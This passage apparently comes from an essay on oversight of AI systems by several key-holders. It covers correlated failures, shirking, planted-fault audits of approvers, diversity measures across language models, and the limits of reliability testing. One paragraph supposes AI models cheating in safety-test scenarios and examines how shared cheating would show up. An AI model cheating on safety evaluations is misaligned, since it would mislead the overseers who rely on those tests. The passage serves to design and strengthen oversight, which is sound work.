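The model applies to five governments that must all approve an AI system, since each may assume that the others have examined it properly, but not to five companies that each guard their own copy, since the others can't stop a theft that one company misses. Shirking, like a common cause of failure, does the most damage where the parties are supposed to back each other up.

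### Choosing parties that fail differently

Parties can sometimes fail together even less often than they would if their failures were independent. In the example with easy and hard cases, suppose one program fails on 20% of the first half of the cases and the other on 20% of the second half. Each still fails 10% of the time, but they never fail together. Almeida and colleagues describe a theory by Littlewood and Miller that allows for this when the teams deliberately use different methods. They also cite later work in which better training and stable specifications greatly reduced joint failures.

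Parties that differ only in label can still fail together, as the coding agents' shared error in three languages showed. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for differences that predict shared failures. They measured how well two models' answers to everyday prompts compress together, after adjusting for the answers' length and the characters in them. Poor compression suggests that the models produce text in different ways. When groups of five models answered by majority vote, groups whose members differed most on this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. The gain is modest, but outsiders can measure closed models this way because the method needs only their answers.

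Clear responsibility can counter shirking. One way to make responsibility clear is to give each key-holder a different part of the model's safety case to check, but then nobody else can catch what a key-holder misses. If each of five parts has one checker who misses 10% of faults, and each part contains a fault, the chance that at least one fault gets through is 41%. A better way is to have every key-holder check the whole case and to test each of them individually. An inspector could occasionally send the key-holders a model with a planted fault and penalise any who approve it, whatever the others do. If this brought each key-holder back to missing 10% of faults, only 0.001% would again get past all five, provided they had no common blind spot. American nuclear sites already use mock attacks to test their guards.

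### How to measure independence among developers

The simplest measurement is to run every developer's models through the same safety tests and publish which cases each model fails, not just its score. Suppose two models each cheat in 100 of 1,000 scenarios. If they were independent, they would both cheat in about 10. If they both cheat in 60, then probably either their cheating has a shared cause or some scenarios are much more likely than others to make any model cheat. Testers can separate these explanations by comparing the pair with other models on the same scenarios. Goel and colleagues' measure, CAPA, makes a simpler correction for accuracy on multiple-choice questions. It is 0 if two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and higher if they agree more.

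To test security, one team could try the same break-in methods on every developer and record which methods work on several. Developers could also give an auditor a confidential list of their suppliers, contractors and evaluators, so that the auditor could work out which developers would be affected if any one of these failed. Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers similarly look for common failure modes and change their designs to remove them.

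Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing has limits when failures must be extremely rare. To be 95% confident that five parties fail together less than 0.001% of the time, a tester would need about 300,000 trials without a joint failure. That is possible with prompts to a model but not with attempted coups or break-ins. Random tests can also understate the danger from an attacker who searches for a shared weakness. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, joint failures occurred in about 0.13% of cases, but an attacker who knew those cases could have caused a joint failure every time. Designers of shared-key systems would do better to assume a common-cause failure rate of a few per cent and check whether the system is still worth having.
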